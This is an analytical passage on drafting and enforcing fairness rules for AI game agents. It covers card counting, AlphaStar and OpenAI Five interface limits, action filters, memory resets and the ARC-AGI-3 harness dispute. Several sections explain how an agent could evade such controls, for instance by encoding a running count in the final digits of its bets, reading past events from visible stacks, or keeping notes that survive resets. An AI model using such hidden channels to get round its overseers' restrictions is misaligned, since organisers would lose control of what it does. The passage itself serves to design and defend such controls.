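In *Ivey v Genting Casinos (UK) Ltd* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that this was cheating. The judges declined to define cheating, but said it normally involves a deliberate act to gain an advantage that is objectively improper, given the nature of the game and its rules, "formal or informal". Ivey called the technique "advantage play", but that label did not settle whether it was cheating, and neither did his sincere belief that it was not.

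The reference to informal rules is much closer to D'Agostino's view than to Suits's, while the New Jersey judges reasoned more like formalists. The courts differed partly because they faced different legal questions. The New Jersey court was deciding who had the power to exclude a player, and the other court was deciding whether a player had broken an implied promise not to cheat.

An objective test helps in judging learned agents because nobody has to establish what the agent believed, though the word "deliberate" remains awkward. The UK judges' distinction between observing and interfering is more useful. They thought that a player who merely noticed the flawed cards and took advantage might not be cheating, but Ivey had taken steps to fix the deck. A card counter only observes, so an organiser who wants to restrict her needs a separate rule about the use of information.

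### Four ways to word the rule

A rule forbidding an advantage can restrict what the agent receives, what it does, what its actions depend on, or how it computes them. Each type of restriction would prohibit something different in card counting.

A *rule on inputs* might read: "In each round, the program may receive only its own cards, the dealer's cards and the result." The organisers can check compliance from the interface and a log of everything that passed through it. But an agent with a hidden state can still count cards across rounds by keeping a running tally of those it is allowed to see, though less accurately because it would miss the other players' cards. To prevent this, the organisers would also have to control its memory.

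A *rule on actions* might read, "The program must stake the same amount in every round." The record of bets is enough to show whether the program complied. The rule removes most of the reward for counting, but it doesn't stop a counter who changes only her moves. A stricter version would prescribe every move from the chart, which would stop her but leave the agent nothing to decide. Either version also catches people who vary their bets for innocent reasons.

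A *rule on dependence* might read: "No bet or move may depend on cards dealt in earlier rounds." This comes closest to what a casino minds about counting. To state it exactly, let *h* be a history, meaning everything the agent has observed and done before a decision, and let *p*(*h*) be the *permitted information* in that history. The policy π obeys the rule if, for every pair of histories *h* and *h*′ that can arise in the game,

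if *p*(*h*) = *p*(*h*′), then π(*a* | *h*) = π(*a* | *h*′) for every action *a*.

Two histories with the same permitted information must therefore lead to the same action probabilities. The agent may receive and remember more than *p*(*h*), as long as its action probabilities would be the same if it had received only *p*(*h*). The condition concerns probabilities because an agent may choose at random, so drawing on 16 one day and standing on it the next does not by itself break the rule.

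In the four-card game, the permitted information before the optional bet is only that one card has gone. Let *b* be the probability that the agent stakes after a black card and *r* the probability that it stakes after a red one. Its expected gain from the optional bet is

½ × *b* × ⅓ − ½ × *r* × ⅓ = (*b* − *r*)/6.

The rule requires *b* = *r*, which makes the gain 0 whether the agent always stakes, never stakes or tosses a coin. An agent with *b* = 1 and *r* = 0 breaks the rule as much as possible and gains the full sixth of a unit.

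An agent breaches the rule if two histories contain the same permitted information but lead it to choose actions with different probabilities. A tester with access to the agent can look for such a pair by replaying hands with the earlier cards changed. One pair proves a breach, but proving compliance would require ruling out every such pair, which is easy with four cards and impossible with six decks. A tester who has only a table record is limited to looking for a statistical connection between bets and earlier cards.

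Most of the difficulty in drafting the rule is in choosing *p*. Suppose a gambler always bets 1% of the money he has left. His stake depends on earlier cards, because they determined his winnings, so the strict wording prohibits his bets even though he has never counted cards. The organisers could add past results to the permitted information, but those results also reveal information about the cards. In the four-card game, where the result of the compulsory bet reveals the first card, this exception would make the rule useless. In blackjack, a win or a loss reveals much less about the cards left in the shoe, so the exception might be tolerable.

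A *rule on method* might read: "The program must not tally the cards from earlier rounds or estimate from them which cards remain." Bridge's ban on aids and Nevada's device statute are also rules on method, though they regulate equipment, not the player's thoughts. The wording quoted here covers a program that keeps a count but never uses it. It may miss a network that responds directly to a few remembered cards without keeping anything recognizable as a tally. The drafters would also need to say how closely a quantity must resemble Hi-Lo to be a count. Showing a breach requires examining the program's code or internal activity, or getting a truthful account from its developer. The program's play can raise suspicion, but it cannot reveal a count that never affects a bet.

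The table applies the last three wordings to six programs. All six receive only the permitted inputs, so none breaks the rule on inputs.

| Program | Rule on actions | Rule on dependence | Rule on method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the chart with equal stakes | Obeys | Obeys | Obeys |
| Counts and varies its stakes | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks |
| Counts and varies only its moves | Obeys | Breaks | Breaks |
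| Counts but never uses the count | Obeys | Obeys | Breaks |
| Does not count, but doubles its stake after a loss | Breaks | Breaks | Obeys |
| Does not count, but varies its stakes at random | Breaks | Obeys | Obeys |

For a casino worried about losing money, the rule on dependence seems the best of the four, with a limit on stakes as an easily added second safeguard. It catches both programs that profit from counting and permits a count that goes unused. Its only questionable result concerns the program that doubles its bet after a loss, which the organisers can settle when they choose *p*. A tournament meant to test a particular way of playing has more reason to regulate method, and will need access to the program to do so.

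Requiring exactly equal probabilities is too strict for most trained networks, because earlier inputs can slightly affect the output for reasons unrelated to counting. A practical rule would allow differences up to a tolerance ε. In the four-card game this limits the gain from the optional bet to ε/6, so a tolerance of 0.03 allows at most 0.005 units per deal. The same tolerance could be far too loose in blackjack, where stakes vary. At a true count of +4, a bet under basic strategy gains about 0.95% of the stake. An agent that moves just 0.01 of probability from the minimum stake to one fifty times larger adds 0.01 × 49 × 0.95%, or about 0.005 minimum stakes, to its expected result for that round, which is roughly the average loss per round of a player who always bets the minimum. Where the range of stakes is wide, the organisers should therefore set a tolerance for the expected stake as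 well as for the probabilities.

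## Limiting what the agent sees and how fast it acts

An organiser can enforce some rules without knowing how an agent makes its decisions, by putting software between the agent and the game. This software can withhold information from the agent's observations. It can also serve as an *action filter*, which delays, blocks or replaces the actions the agent proposes. Most experience with such restrictions comes from video games, where a program's advantages in sight and speed are easier to notice than in blackjack.

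| Restriction | What it guarantees for any agent | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| A camera view in place of the whole map | Details hidden outside the view do not reach the agent at that moment | Remember what it saw there earlier |
| Screen pixels in place of a list of objects | The agent receives nothing that the screen does not show | Read the screen faster than a person |
| A fixed reaction delay | No action responds to an event more recent than the delay | Predict the event |
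| A cap on actions in a time window | The number of actions in the window stays within the cap | Choose and aim each action better than a person |
| A filter for listed patterns | No action that the filter detects reaches the game | Get the same result in a way that is not on the list |

The guarantees depend on the organiser running this software and on the agent having no other connection to the game.

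### How AlphaStar's interface changed

StarCraft II is a real-time war game in which two players gather resources, build armies and command them. Each player picks one of three races with different units. The screen shows a small part of the map at a time, through a camera that the player can move. Enemy units stay hidden unless one of the player's own units is close enough to see them.

In December 2018, DeepMind's agent AlphaStar beat the professional players Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa) and Dario Wünsch (TLO) 5–0 each. Komincz was among the strongest players in the world, while Wünsch was not playing his usual race. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's announcement of the results, explains that the agent received a list of all visible units and their properties directly from the game. It did not have to move a camera, so it in effect played with the whole map in view.

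DeepMind argued that AlphaStar had not won by speed. It averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took 350 milliseconds on average to react. Five days later, the company clarified that TLO's number was high because he used rapid-fire keys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

According to Canaan and colleagues, the main criticism was that AlphaStar controlled many units at once too efficiently. A commenter on *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, an online analysis of the matches, gave the example of Stalkers and Immortals, two types of unit that the game's designers had balanced for human players. A big army of Stalkers should lose to a big army of Immortals, but it can win if the player controls each Stalker well enough.

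For a live match in January 2019, DeepMind used a prototype that had to move a camera, and MaNa won. This single game can't show that the camera caused the loss, because the prototype had also trained for only seven days, while the December agents came from a 14-day training run. On DeepMind's internal leaderboard, the camera version was almost as strong as a new agent that saw the whole map. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had beaten the professionals through better decisions, and not through its click rate, reaction time or view of the map. The leaderboard result supports this for the view of the map, at least in games between agents, but it provides no evidence about the bursts.

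*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a more restricted version, designed in consultation with professional players and the game's publisher. It used an in-game camera and could make at most 22 non-duplicate actions in five seconds. For an enemy unit outside the camera view, it received only the owner, type and position. Among agents trained only to imitate human games, the version with a camera beat the game's built-in "elite" opponent 87% of the time, compared with 96% for the version without one.

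The new interface still differed from a human's screen. According to Vinyals and colleagues, it listed facts that a person must infer or remember, such as a visible enemy's armour upgrades, the time until its next attack, and units hidden behind other units. The agent could select its own units anywhere on the map. It could also aim at points outside the camera view more accurately than a person could, though it was less accurate than a person inside the view. Vinyals and colleagues say the agent did not seem to exploit these extra abilities, because it had started by imitating people.

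This version played anonymously on the game's public server and finished above 99.8% of ranked players with all three races. TLO called it "very fair", though he had helped design the limits and was an author of the paper. MaNa, who was not an author, also welcomed the caps and the camera. The paper includes no rematch against the two professionals under the new limits, so the published results do not show whether AlphaStar would still have won 10–0.

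### Averages, bursts and useful actions

Suppose a tournament allows 300 actions per minute. An agent makes 2 actions a second for 50 quiet seconds, then 20 a second during a ten-second battle. Its total is 100 + 200 = 300, so it obeys the rule, even though it fought the battle at a rate of 1,200 actions per minute. A person who made a steady 6 actions a second would break the rule, because they would make 360 actions in the minute.

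Measuring the action rate over shorter windows catches the burst. The December version of AlphaStar had four limits on its actions per minute, all applied at once: 600 over any 5 seconds, 400 over any 15, 320 over any 30 and 300 over any 60. The table converts these rates into numbers of actions and applies them, together with the 2019 cap, to the agent in the example.

| Window | Most actions allowed | Example agent's busiest window |
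|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 300 | 300 |
| 30 seconds | 160 | 240 |
| 15 seconds | 100 | 210 |
| 5 seconds | 50 | 100 |
| 5 seconds (2019 version) | 22 | 100 |

The agent passes only the first test. But even a five-second window allows a short burst. StarCraft II advances in steps of 45 milliseconds, or about 22 a second. An agent that acted at every step would reach the December limit after 2.25 seconds and the 2019 limit after one second. The cap should also apply to every five-second stretch, wherever it starts. If the count restarts at fixed times, an agent can take 22 actions at the end of one window and 22 more at the start of the next, or 44 in two seconds.

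The organiser also has to decide what counts as an action. Human players often repeat an order several times out of habit. Suppose in five seconds a person makes 30 actions, of which 20 are repeats, and an agent makes 22, all useful. If every action counts towards a cap of 22, only the person exceeds it. If repeats don't count, both stay within the cap, but the agent makes 22 useful actions and the person makes 10.

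AlphaStar's public games show a milder version of this. StarCraft II reports both a player's actions per minute and an "effective" rate, which is meant to exclude useless actions. The table gives both, from data that Vinyals and colleagues published. The peak is the rate that the player exceeded only 0.1% of the time.

| Race | All actions, average: AlphaStar / humans | Effective actions, average: AlphaStar / humans | Effective actions, peak: AlphaStar / humans |
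|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 200 / 260 | 183 / 174 | 487 / 671 |
| Protoss | 205 / 234 | 187 / 165 | 503 / 739 |
| Zerg | 259 / 317 | 211 / 205 | 655 / 1,259 |

AlphaStar was slower than its human opponents with every race by the first measure and slightly faster by the second. Its peak speeds were lower than theirs, which suggests that the five-second cap limited the bursts that had caused trouble in December.

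The cap and the game's own counter also use different units. According to a footnote to DeepMind's October announcement, also titled *AlphaStar* (2019), one agent action can combine selecting units, choosing an ability and picking a target, which the game counts as up to three actions. Camera movements count towards the cap but not on the game's counter. A cap of 22 agent actions in five seconds is 264 per minute, which converts to at most 792 on the game's counter. The Zerg agent nevertheless peaked at 1,192 on that counter. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that converting between the two is "non-trivial". A tournament that publishes a cap should therefore also publish its counting method.

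A tighter cap does not necessarily make an agent much weaker. Vinyals and colleagues trained agents under different caps in a simplified setting with one map and one race, and rated them on games against a fixed set of other agents.

| Cap, relative to AlphaStar's | Rating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No cap | 1,392 |

Halving the cap barely weakened the agent, and removing it made the agent worse. The paper's rating formula implies that the agent with the normal cap would beat the uncapped one about 64% of the time. An uncapped agent can do everything a capped one can, so the difference must come from what it learned. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that its training went more into refining unit control than into learning varied strategies. TLO told Rock Paper Shotgun, in *We spoke to Google about their AI*, that play before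 the limits was "a little bit degenerate", often relying on one type of unit and one perfectly executed attack. But these ratings come from games between agents, and a person might find the uncapped agent harder to beat.

Some experienced players doubt that capping an agent's action rate addresses its real advantage. In the comments on *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, a former semi-professional argued that people can already press keys fast enough to control each unit individually, but they can't decide what to do that quickly. If he is right, an agent limited to a human number of actions will still choose better actions in a crowded battle. Another commenter pointed to precision, since a person sometimes clicks on the wrong unit and the agent presumably does not. A third proposed giving the agent a simulated mouse with momentum, which it would have to push around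 the screen. That would reduce the agent's advantage in precision but not in decision speed, which many players would call skill.

### Reaction delays

With a fixed delay *d*, an action that takes effect at time *t* can depend only on what the agent observed up to *t* − *d*, not on more recent events. The organiser can guarantee this for any agent by delaying either its observations or its actions.

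*At Human Speed* (2018) tested such a delay in the fighting game Super Smash Bros. The researchers held back each action for a fixed time after the agent chose it, and performance fell drastically as the delay grew. They then added a second network that predicted the state of the game when the action would take effect. With it, the agents could challenge world-class players while reacting no faster than a human. The agents still could not respond to a surprise before the delay had passed, but much of what happens in a fight is predictable, and they had learned to anticipate it, as good human players do.

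AlphaStar's delay varied, and the agent partly controlled it. In the 2019 version, processing and network latency put about 110 milliseconds between an observation and the resulting action. The agent also chose how long to wait before looking at the game again, which was 370 milliseconds on average. If every wait had lasted 370 milliseconds, an unexpected event would on average have fallen halfway through the wait, and the agent would have reacted after about 185 + 110 = 295 milliseconds. Only the 110 milliseconds were outside the agent's control, and faster hardware would reduce them. An agent that expects a battle can choose shorter waits, so an average delay is a much weaker limit on reaction speed than a fixed one.

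A reaction delay does not remove all of an agent's advantages over people, as OpenAI Five shows. OpenAI built it to play Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five each try to destroy the other's base. Its reaction time was 200 milliseconds. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI's own account, gives about 250 milliseconds as the typical human reaction time to something seen, so the two seem comparable. But Canaan and colleagues report that the AI researcher Mike Cook saw the agents interrupt spells and combine powerful abilities in ways that looked impossible for people.

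The interface helps to explain this. OpenAI Five received the health and attack strength of every visible unit as numbers, all at once, whereas a person has to click on the units one by one. It also selected an ability and a target directly, without moving a mouse. Human players spend time finding the information and carrying out the decision, and a delay of 200 milliseconds doesn't make up for either. Five agents that trained together and read the same precise data can also often act at the same moment without any signal, while five people have to talk to each other or guess what the others will do. An article in Motherboard compared the agents to a team with "programmable mice and telepathy", and noted that tournaments had disqualified human players for using such mice.

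OpenAI Five beat a team of strong semi-professionals in 2018, lost to professionals later that year, and beat the world champions, OG, in April 2019. The public then played against it for four days, and it won 99.4% of the competitive games, counting games its opponents abandoned as wins. One human team beat it ten times in a row. These results don't separate the effect of the interface from the effect of better strategy, because OpenAI changed the agent between matches and relaxed some of the restrictions on the game.

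### Playing from the screen

The most direct way to remove the advantage of reading game data is to give the agent only the picture on the screen. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) did this for a version of capture the flag in the shooting game Quake III Arena. Players try to carry the other team's flag back to their own base. They can "tag" opponents by shooting them, and a tagged player drops the flag if carrying it and is sent back to base. The agents saw the pixels of their own first-person view and the points they scored, and acted through a simulated gamepad.

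The agents won more often than strong human players, and pairs of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than pairs of people. Two professional game testers who practised against one pair of agents for twelve hours won only a quarter of their games.

An agent that plays from pixels cannot detect an opponent behind a wall, but it can still be quicker and more accurate than a person. Jaderberg and colleagues found that agents attempted a tag 258 milliseconds after an opponent came into view, compared with 559 milliseconds for humans. The agents hit with 80% of their tags, compared with 48% for the humans. However, the agents saw the screen at a lower resolution, which put them at a disadvantage. They made only 0.5% of their tags at long range, compared with 17% for the humans.

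Organisers should base a delay on measurements of human players doing the same task in the same game. People took more than twice the usual figure of 250 milliseconds to react in this game, presumably because they had to recognise the opponent and aim as well as notice movement. An organiser who relied on the usual figure would consider these agents about as fast as people, but making the averages equal would require an extra delay of about 300 milliseconds.

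Jaderberg and colleagues also tested how much of the agents' advantage came from their aim. They reduced the agents' accuracy to about the human level without retraining them. The agents won less often but still did better than people, so accuracy was only part of their advantage. This result is stronger because the agents might have recovered some of the loss if they had trained with the worse aim. However, they kept their faster reactions, so a test that impaired both aim and reaction speed would better show whether they also had better tactics.

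### Blocking listed actions

A filter can also look at what an action does. Chua, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Action Interference for AI Control of AlphaStar in StarCraft II*, describe one for a replication of AlphaStar. The trained policy π proposes an action *a*, and the filter sends on

- *a*, if enough time has passed since the last action and a detector finds no forbidden pattern in it;
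- a "no-op", an instruction to do nothing, otherwise.

The filter does not change the policy, so an organiser can add it to somebody else's agent without retraining the agent. The design also includes a log of every proposal and decision, which a referee could check afterwards.

A guarantee of this kind covers only what the detector catches. This system's detector looks for patterns that Chua and colleagues class as toxic, such as harassing the opponent's workers. An agent that cannot attack workers might block their path to the resources instead, and somebody would have to add that to the list of patterns. Choosing the patterns also requires a judgement about the game. In DeepMind's first training run, some agents learned to sacrifice two flying units to disrupt an opponent's workers, and DeepMind presented this as a strategic discovery.

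Blocking an action also changes what follows. Chua and colleagues point out that an agent may keep proposing the forbidden action or abandon a plan halfway through, so the filtered agent is in effect a different player from the one its developers trained. It also matters what the filter substitutes for the blocked action. Doing nothing for a moment is fairly harmless in StarCraft, but in blackjack it amounts to standing, which can be a costly mistake or exactly what a card counter wanted. A blackjack filter would do better to substitute the basic strategy move.

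In a study by Chua and colleagues, players rated the fairness of a rate-limited opponent at 2.62 out of 5 if they had been told how capable it was, and at 3.90 if they had not. With only 23 responses, the comparison is purely descriptive.

Researchers who build human-like agents must also choose such limits, because a bot that aims perfectly doesn't seem human. *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (Świechowski and Ślęzak, 2025) reviews 54 papers and lists restrictions on sight, hearing, memory, attention and reaction time. It describes choosing the right settings as an open problem that differs from game to game. Removing a bot's superhuman precision often leaves it too weak to be believable, which suggests that the precision made up for poor decisions. An organiser can therefore limit an agent's precision as a rough test of what its success depends on,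 as Jaderberg and colleagues did with accuracy.

Świechowski and Ślęzak also trained a network to tell bots from people in a tactical war game. It reached an F1 score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect and both missed bots and false alarms lower the score. An earlier method that used only numerical features had reached 0.58. Bots can evidently be recognised from their play in at least one game, but a bot that plays unlike a person may still be playing fairly.

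### The same restrictions in card games

The four-card game shows how differently these restrictions affect an agent whose advantage is memory. Delaying what the agent sees by one card would remove the whole gain, because the agent could not learn the first card's colour, or the result of the compulsory bet, until after the second draw.

A cap on how often the agent may bet does much less. If it may make the optional bet in only half of all deals, on average, it still gains almost the full 1/6 unit per deal, because it bets only after a black card and the first card is black half the time. If the cap is one deal in four, it bets after half of the black cards and gains 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12 unit per deal. This halves its profit, but every bet still depends on the first card.

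In blackjack, even the delay does not prevent card counting. An agent that learns about each round one round late misses perhaps eight of the 312 cards in a six-deck shoe and can count the rest. Hiding the other players' cards or fixing the stake with a filter does not prevent counting either, for the same reasons that rules on inputs and actions do not. Preventing it requires limiting what information the agent carries from one round to the next.

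## Limiting what the agent remembers and infers

An agent that keeps no information from one round to the next cannot count cards. Organisers can build an agent without memory, clear its memory at set times, delete earlier cards from its input, or train it to forget a particular fact. They can also change the game so that remembering gives the agent no advantage.

### Removing or clearing the memory

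A policy without memory chooses using only the current observation *o*, so its action probabilities have the form π(*a* | *o*) instead of π(*a* | *h*). If the observation contains only permitted information, the policy is certain to obey the rule on dependence, and nobody has to inspect the network. A blackjack agent without memory would see its own hand and the dealer's visible card during the round, and no cards when it places its bet.

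How much this weakens the agent depends on the game. A basic-strategy player loses nothing, while the card counter in van der Genugten's simulation loses her whole profit. In the four-card game, the gain falls from 1/6 unit per deal to 0. Monteiro and colleagues' results suggest that the loss in Higher Lower may be small.

Many games require some memory, so organisers may prefer to clear it at set times. A recurrent agent can reset its hidden state to the starting value after each deal and still remember what happened earlier in the current one, which matters in games like poker. To stop the agent from using forbidden information, the reset has to come after it sees the information and before it makes the decision. In the four-card game, both cards are drawn in the same deal, so a reset between deals leaves the gain of 1/6 unchanged, and only a reset between the first card and the optional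 bet removes it.

A reset must also cover everything the agent can write to. Clearing the hidden state leaves saved files intact, and an agent that keeps learning during a tournament stores traces of past rounds in its weights. For a language-model agent whose memory is text, the organisers can start each round with a fresh prompt that leaves out the earlier cards. They must also delete the model's own notes, because a note such as "bet more next round" gives the agent the benefit of counting without mentioning a card. Deleting past cards from a recurrent agent's input is much less effective, since the agent may already have counted them in its hidden state.

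Making the agent's memory less precise may not be enough. The agent in *Blackjack Betting Agent* beat a conventional card counter with the help of a count that was rounded, as a human's would be, though the students could easily have let it track every card exactly.

A more selective method trains the hidden state to carry no information about one chosen variable. During training, a second network called an adversary receives the agent's hidden state and tries to predict that variable, for example the colour of the first card. The agent then learns to maximise

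expected reward − λ × (the adversary's success),

where λ sets how heavily the adversary's success counts against the agent. The two networks keep training against each other, and ideally the adversary ends up guessing.

The four-card game shows how much an imperfect result would matter. Suppose the best possible predictor, given everything the agent uses for its decision, predicts the first card's colour correctly with probability *q*. One available predictor uses the agent's own choice, guessing "black" if the agent stakes and "red" if it passes. If the agent stakes with probability *b* after black and *r* after red, this guess is right with probability ½ + (*b* − *r*)/2, which cannot exceed *q*. So *b* − *r* is at most 2*q* − 1, and the agent's gain is at most (2*q* − 1)/6. If *q* is 0.55, the agent can gain at most 1/60 unit per deal, a tenth of the full value of memory.

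This guarantee requires the best possible predictor, and training supplies only one particular adversary. If that adversary fails, a better one might still succeed.

Choosing which variable to remove is also difficult in blackjack. The Hi-Lo count has a correlation of 0.96 with the weights that van der Genugten fitted, so the part of the player's changing odds that it misses has a standard deviation √(1 − 0.96²) = 0.28 times as large as the whole. Even if training removed every trace of the Hi-Lo count, an agent could still track that part and know something about when to raise its bet. The advantage would rarely overcome the house edge until late in the shoe, but the agent would still be counting cards.

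### The dispute over ARC-AGI-3

Restricting memory can greatly weaken a strong agent, as a 2026 dispute over a set of games called ARC-AGI-3 shows. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) presents the set as a test of how AI agents handle unfamiliar, abstract, turn-based games. The agent receives no instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. The dispute is about how much of the remembering the software around the model should do. Nobody considers it unfair for the agent to remember what its earlier moves did.

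That software is called a *harness*. A language model keeps nothing by itself between requests, so the harness sends it the current state of the game and some of its history. Whoever designs the harness therefore decides what the model can remember.

The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the test, at first gave every model the same plain harness. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the foundation wanted to measure the model's own intelligence, not the human intelligence that goes into building a harness for a particular task. In a test with Duke University, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

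In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI complained that this harness made its models forget. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only a record of past moves with brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI reran its model GPT-5.6 Sol with the reasoning retained and with *compaction*, which summarises old messages instead of deleting them. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

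ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet largely accepted the point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that every customer can use. He saw "a potential parity issue" if companies used different settings, but thought this was acceptable as long as everyone reported their settings and costs clearly.

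When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, which the testers can read. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form the testers cannot read, and uses compaction for long conversations. The table shows the scores and costs at four levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

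| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the 99.9% score. In a footnote, OpenAI says that it changed two settings to match real use better, and that neither change specifically targets ARC-AGI-3. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to comparing this score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a widely repeated comparison that TNW itself had printed. Sol, the older model, scored 7.8% with the standard harness, so the comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%.

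ARC Prize defends the Standard harness on the grounds that it treats all companies' models alike and that a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. In its view, the Provider Adapter instead measures how well a model performs with the memory features its maker designed for it. ARC Prize now reports the two kinds of result separately and labels each with the harness used. OpenAI argues that a test should use the settings people use in its products, since it also trains its models under those conditions.

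Both positions are reasonable, and a tournament organiser would have to choose between them. If the contest is between models, all entrants should have the same memory. If it is between complete systems, each developer can supply its own memory software, but then a win may reflect better software.

The difference of about 36 points at maximum effort reflects more than the value of memory. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the Standard harness also puts Astra in a situation it was not trained for, and an agent trained with notes alone might lose less. ARC Prize also does not test the two features separately. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra should have had little private reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7%, so much of the benefit may come from how the adapter handles the conversation. Each score comes from a single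 run, so the small differences among the Provider Adapter scores are meaningless, but variation between runs is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

The Standard harness has another advantage for an organiser who wants to forbid some uses of memory, because a referee can read the notes. Reading them takes some effort, since Astra developed its own shorthand, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which combines a turn counter with the player's position, load and direction. A third harness, PRO-LONG, let Astra run code. In a maze game, Astra used it to write separate programs for finding a route, fighting guards and modelling patrols. Clearing the conversation would not delete those programs.

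### How memory returns through the environment

An agent without memory can still infer past events if they changed something it can see. In the four-card game, suppose every player starts a deal with a stack of 10 units and can see the stack before the optional bet. By then, the compulsory bet on red has left the stack at 9 if the first card was black or 11 if it was red. A policy with no memory can therefore bet at 9 and pass at 11, gaining the full 1/6 unit per deal.

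Such a policy is as simple as the basic strategy chart, and an agent would easily learn it through ordinary reward training. Removing the agent's hidden state would not make it safe, because the observation would still contain forbidden information.

The obvious remedy is to hide the stack until after the optional bet. The dealer could also settle both bets at the end of the deal, so that the stack stays at 10 while the player decides. If the stack has to remain visible, a random starting amount makes it harder to interpret. If the stack starts at 10 or 12 with equal probability, and the agent can't see which, a stack of 9 still means the card was black and a stack of 13 means it was red, but 11 is equally likely after either colour. The agent profits only when it sees 9, which happens in a quarter of deals, so it gains 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12. With *k* equally likely starting stacks, each 2 units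 above the last, the gain is 1/(6*k*), or 1/60 of a unit for ten stacks.

Blackjack has more channels of this kind.

| What the agent can see | What it reveals | How to close the channel |
|---|---|---|
| Its own stack | Whether earlier bets won, and so a little about the cards dealt | Hide the stack when the agent bets |
| Face-up discards | The cards themselves | Turn them face down |
| The height of the discard pile | How many decks remain, but not which cards | Cover the pile |
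| Other players' bets | Whether a player who counts thinks the shoe is favourable | Reveal bets only after everyone has placed them |
| Its own previous bet | Anything the agent encoded in the amount | Hide the bet, or allow very few sizes |

Another player's bets can reveal far more than the agent's own stack does. An agent that sees a card counter's bet before placing its own can match it every round and follow basic strategy. It would earn about as much as the counter, even with no memory and without having seen any earlier cards.

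The last channel in the table is different because the agent creates the mark itself. Suppose the agent can see its previous bet and the last round's cards when it bets again. It could read the old count from the final digits of the previous bet, add the values of those cards, and choose a new bet whose final digits record the new count. A bet of 1,003 chips is almost the same size as one of 1,000 but can store a running count of +3. An agent might not learn such a complicated scheme from reward training, but a developer could easily program it.

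### Making memory worthless

Organisers who close these channels one by one may miss one. If they instead change the game so that the past does not help predict the next card, it no longer matters what the agent remembers or how.

In the four-card game, the dealer can put the first card back and shuffle before the second draw. The second card is then red half the time whatever came before, so the optional bet is worth 0 to every player. Adding cards has a weaker effect. If the dealer combines *m* of the four-card packs, the difference between the chances of red and black after a black first card is 1/(4*m* − 1), and memory is worth half of that:

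| Packs | Value of remembering the first card |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 = 0.167 |
| 2 | 1/14 = 0.071 |
| 6 | 1/46 = 0.022 |
| 8 | 1/62 = 0.016 |

Shuffling earlier helps because memory becomes more valuable as fewer cards remain. Suppose the dealer dealt all four cards of a pack and offered an optional bet on red before each card after the first. A player who remembered every card would gain an average of 1/6 unit on the second card, 1/6 on the third and 1/2 on the fourth, when she would know which card was left. Shuffling after two cards removes four fifths of the total gain.

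The same calculation for blackjack shows how far the Hi-Lo true count typically strays from zero. If the dealer has dealt a fraction *f* of a shoe of *D* decks, the standard deviation of the true count is

52 × √[ (10/13) × *f* / ((1 − *f*)(52*D* − 1)) ],

where 10/13 is the variance of one card's Hi-Lo value.

| Decks | A quarter dealt | Half dealt | Three quarters dealt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 6.4 | 11.1 |
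| 6 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.9 |

A card counter following basic strategy needs a true count somewhere between +1.3 and +2 before the bet favours her. The count is often above that level when three quarters of a six-deck shoe has been dealt. Adding two decks lowers the typical count only from 4.5 to 3.9, while shuffling at the halfway point lowers it to 2.6. Casinos that already use six decks should therefore gain more from shuffling earlier than from adding decks.

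Casinos also respond to counters by cutting payouts, as the Illinois students mention. A casino might, for example, pay 6 to 5 on a blackjack instead of 3 to 2. A player gets a blackjack in about 4.7% of hands and would receive 0.3 of a stake less each time, which comes to roughly 1.4% of the stake per round. If each point of true count is worth half a percent to the player, a counter would need a count almost three points higher to break even. But the cut penalizes every customer for what a few do, and a counter who waits for a high enough count can still profit.

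Reshuffling after every round is the most reliable of these changes. Players can then use only the cards they see in the current round, which the rule in most casinos would permit anyway. Reshuffling takes time, and the Atlantic City casino that barred Kenneth Uston resisted changes to the rules for that reason. The delay is negligible in a tournament between programs, because a computer can shuffle six decks in far less than a second. Unless the tournament is meant to test memory, its organisers have little reason not to reshuffle after every round.

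### Inference from other players' actions

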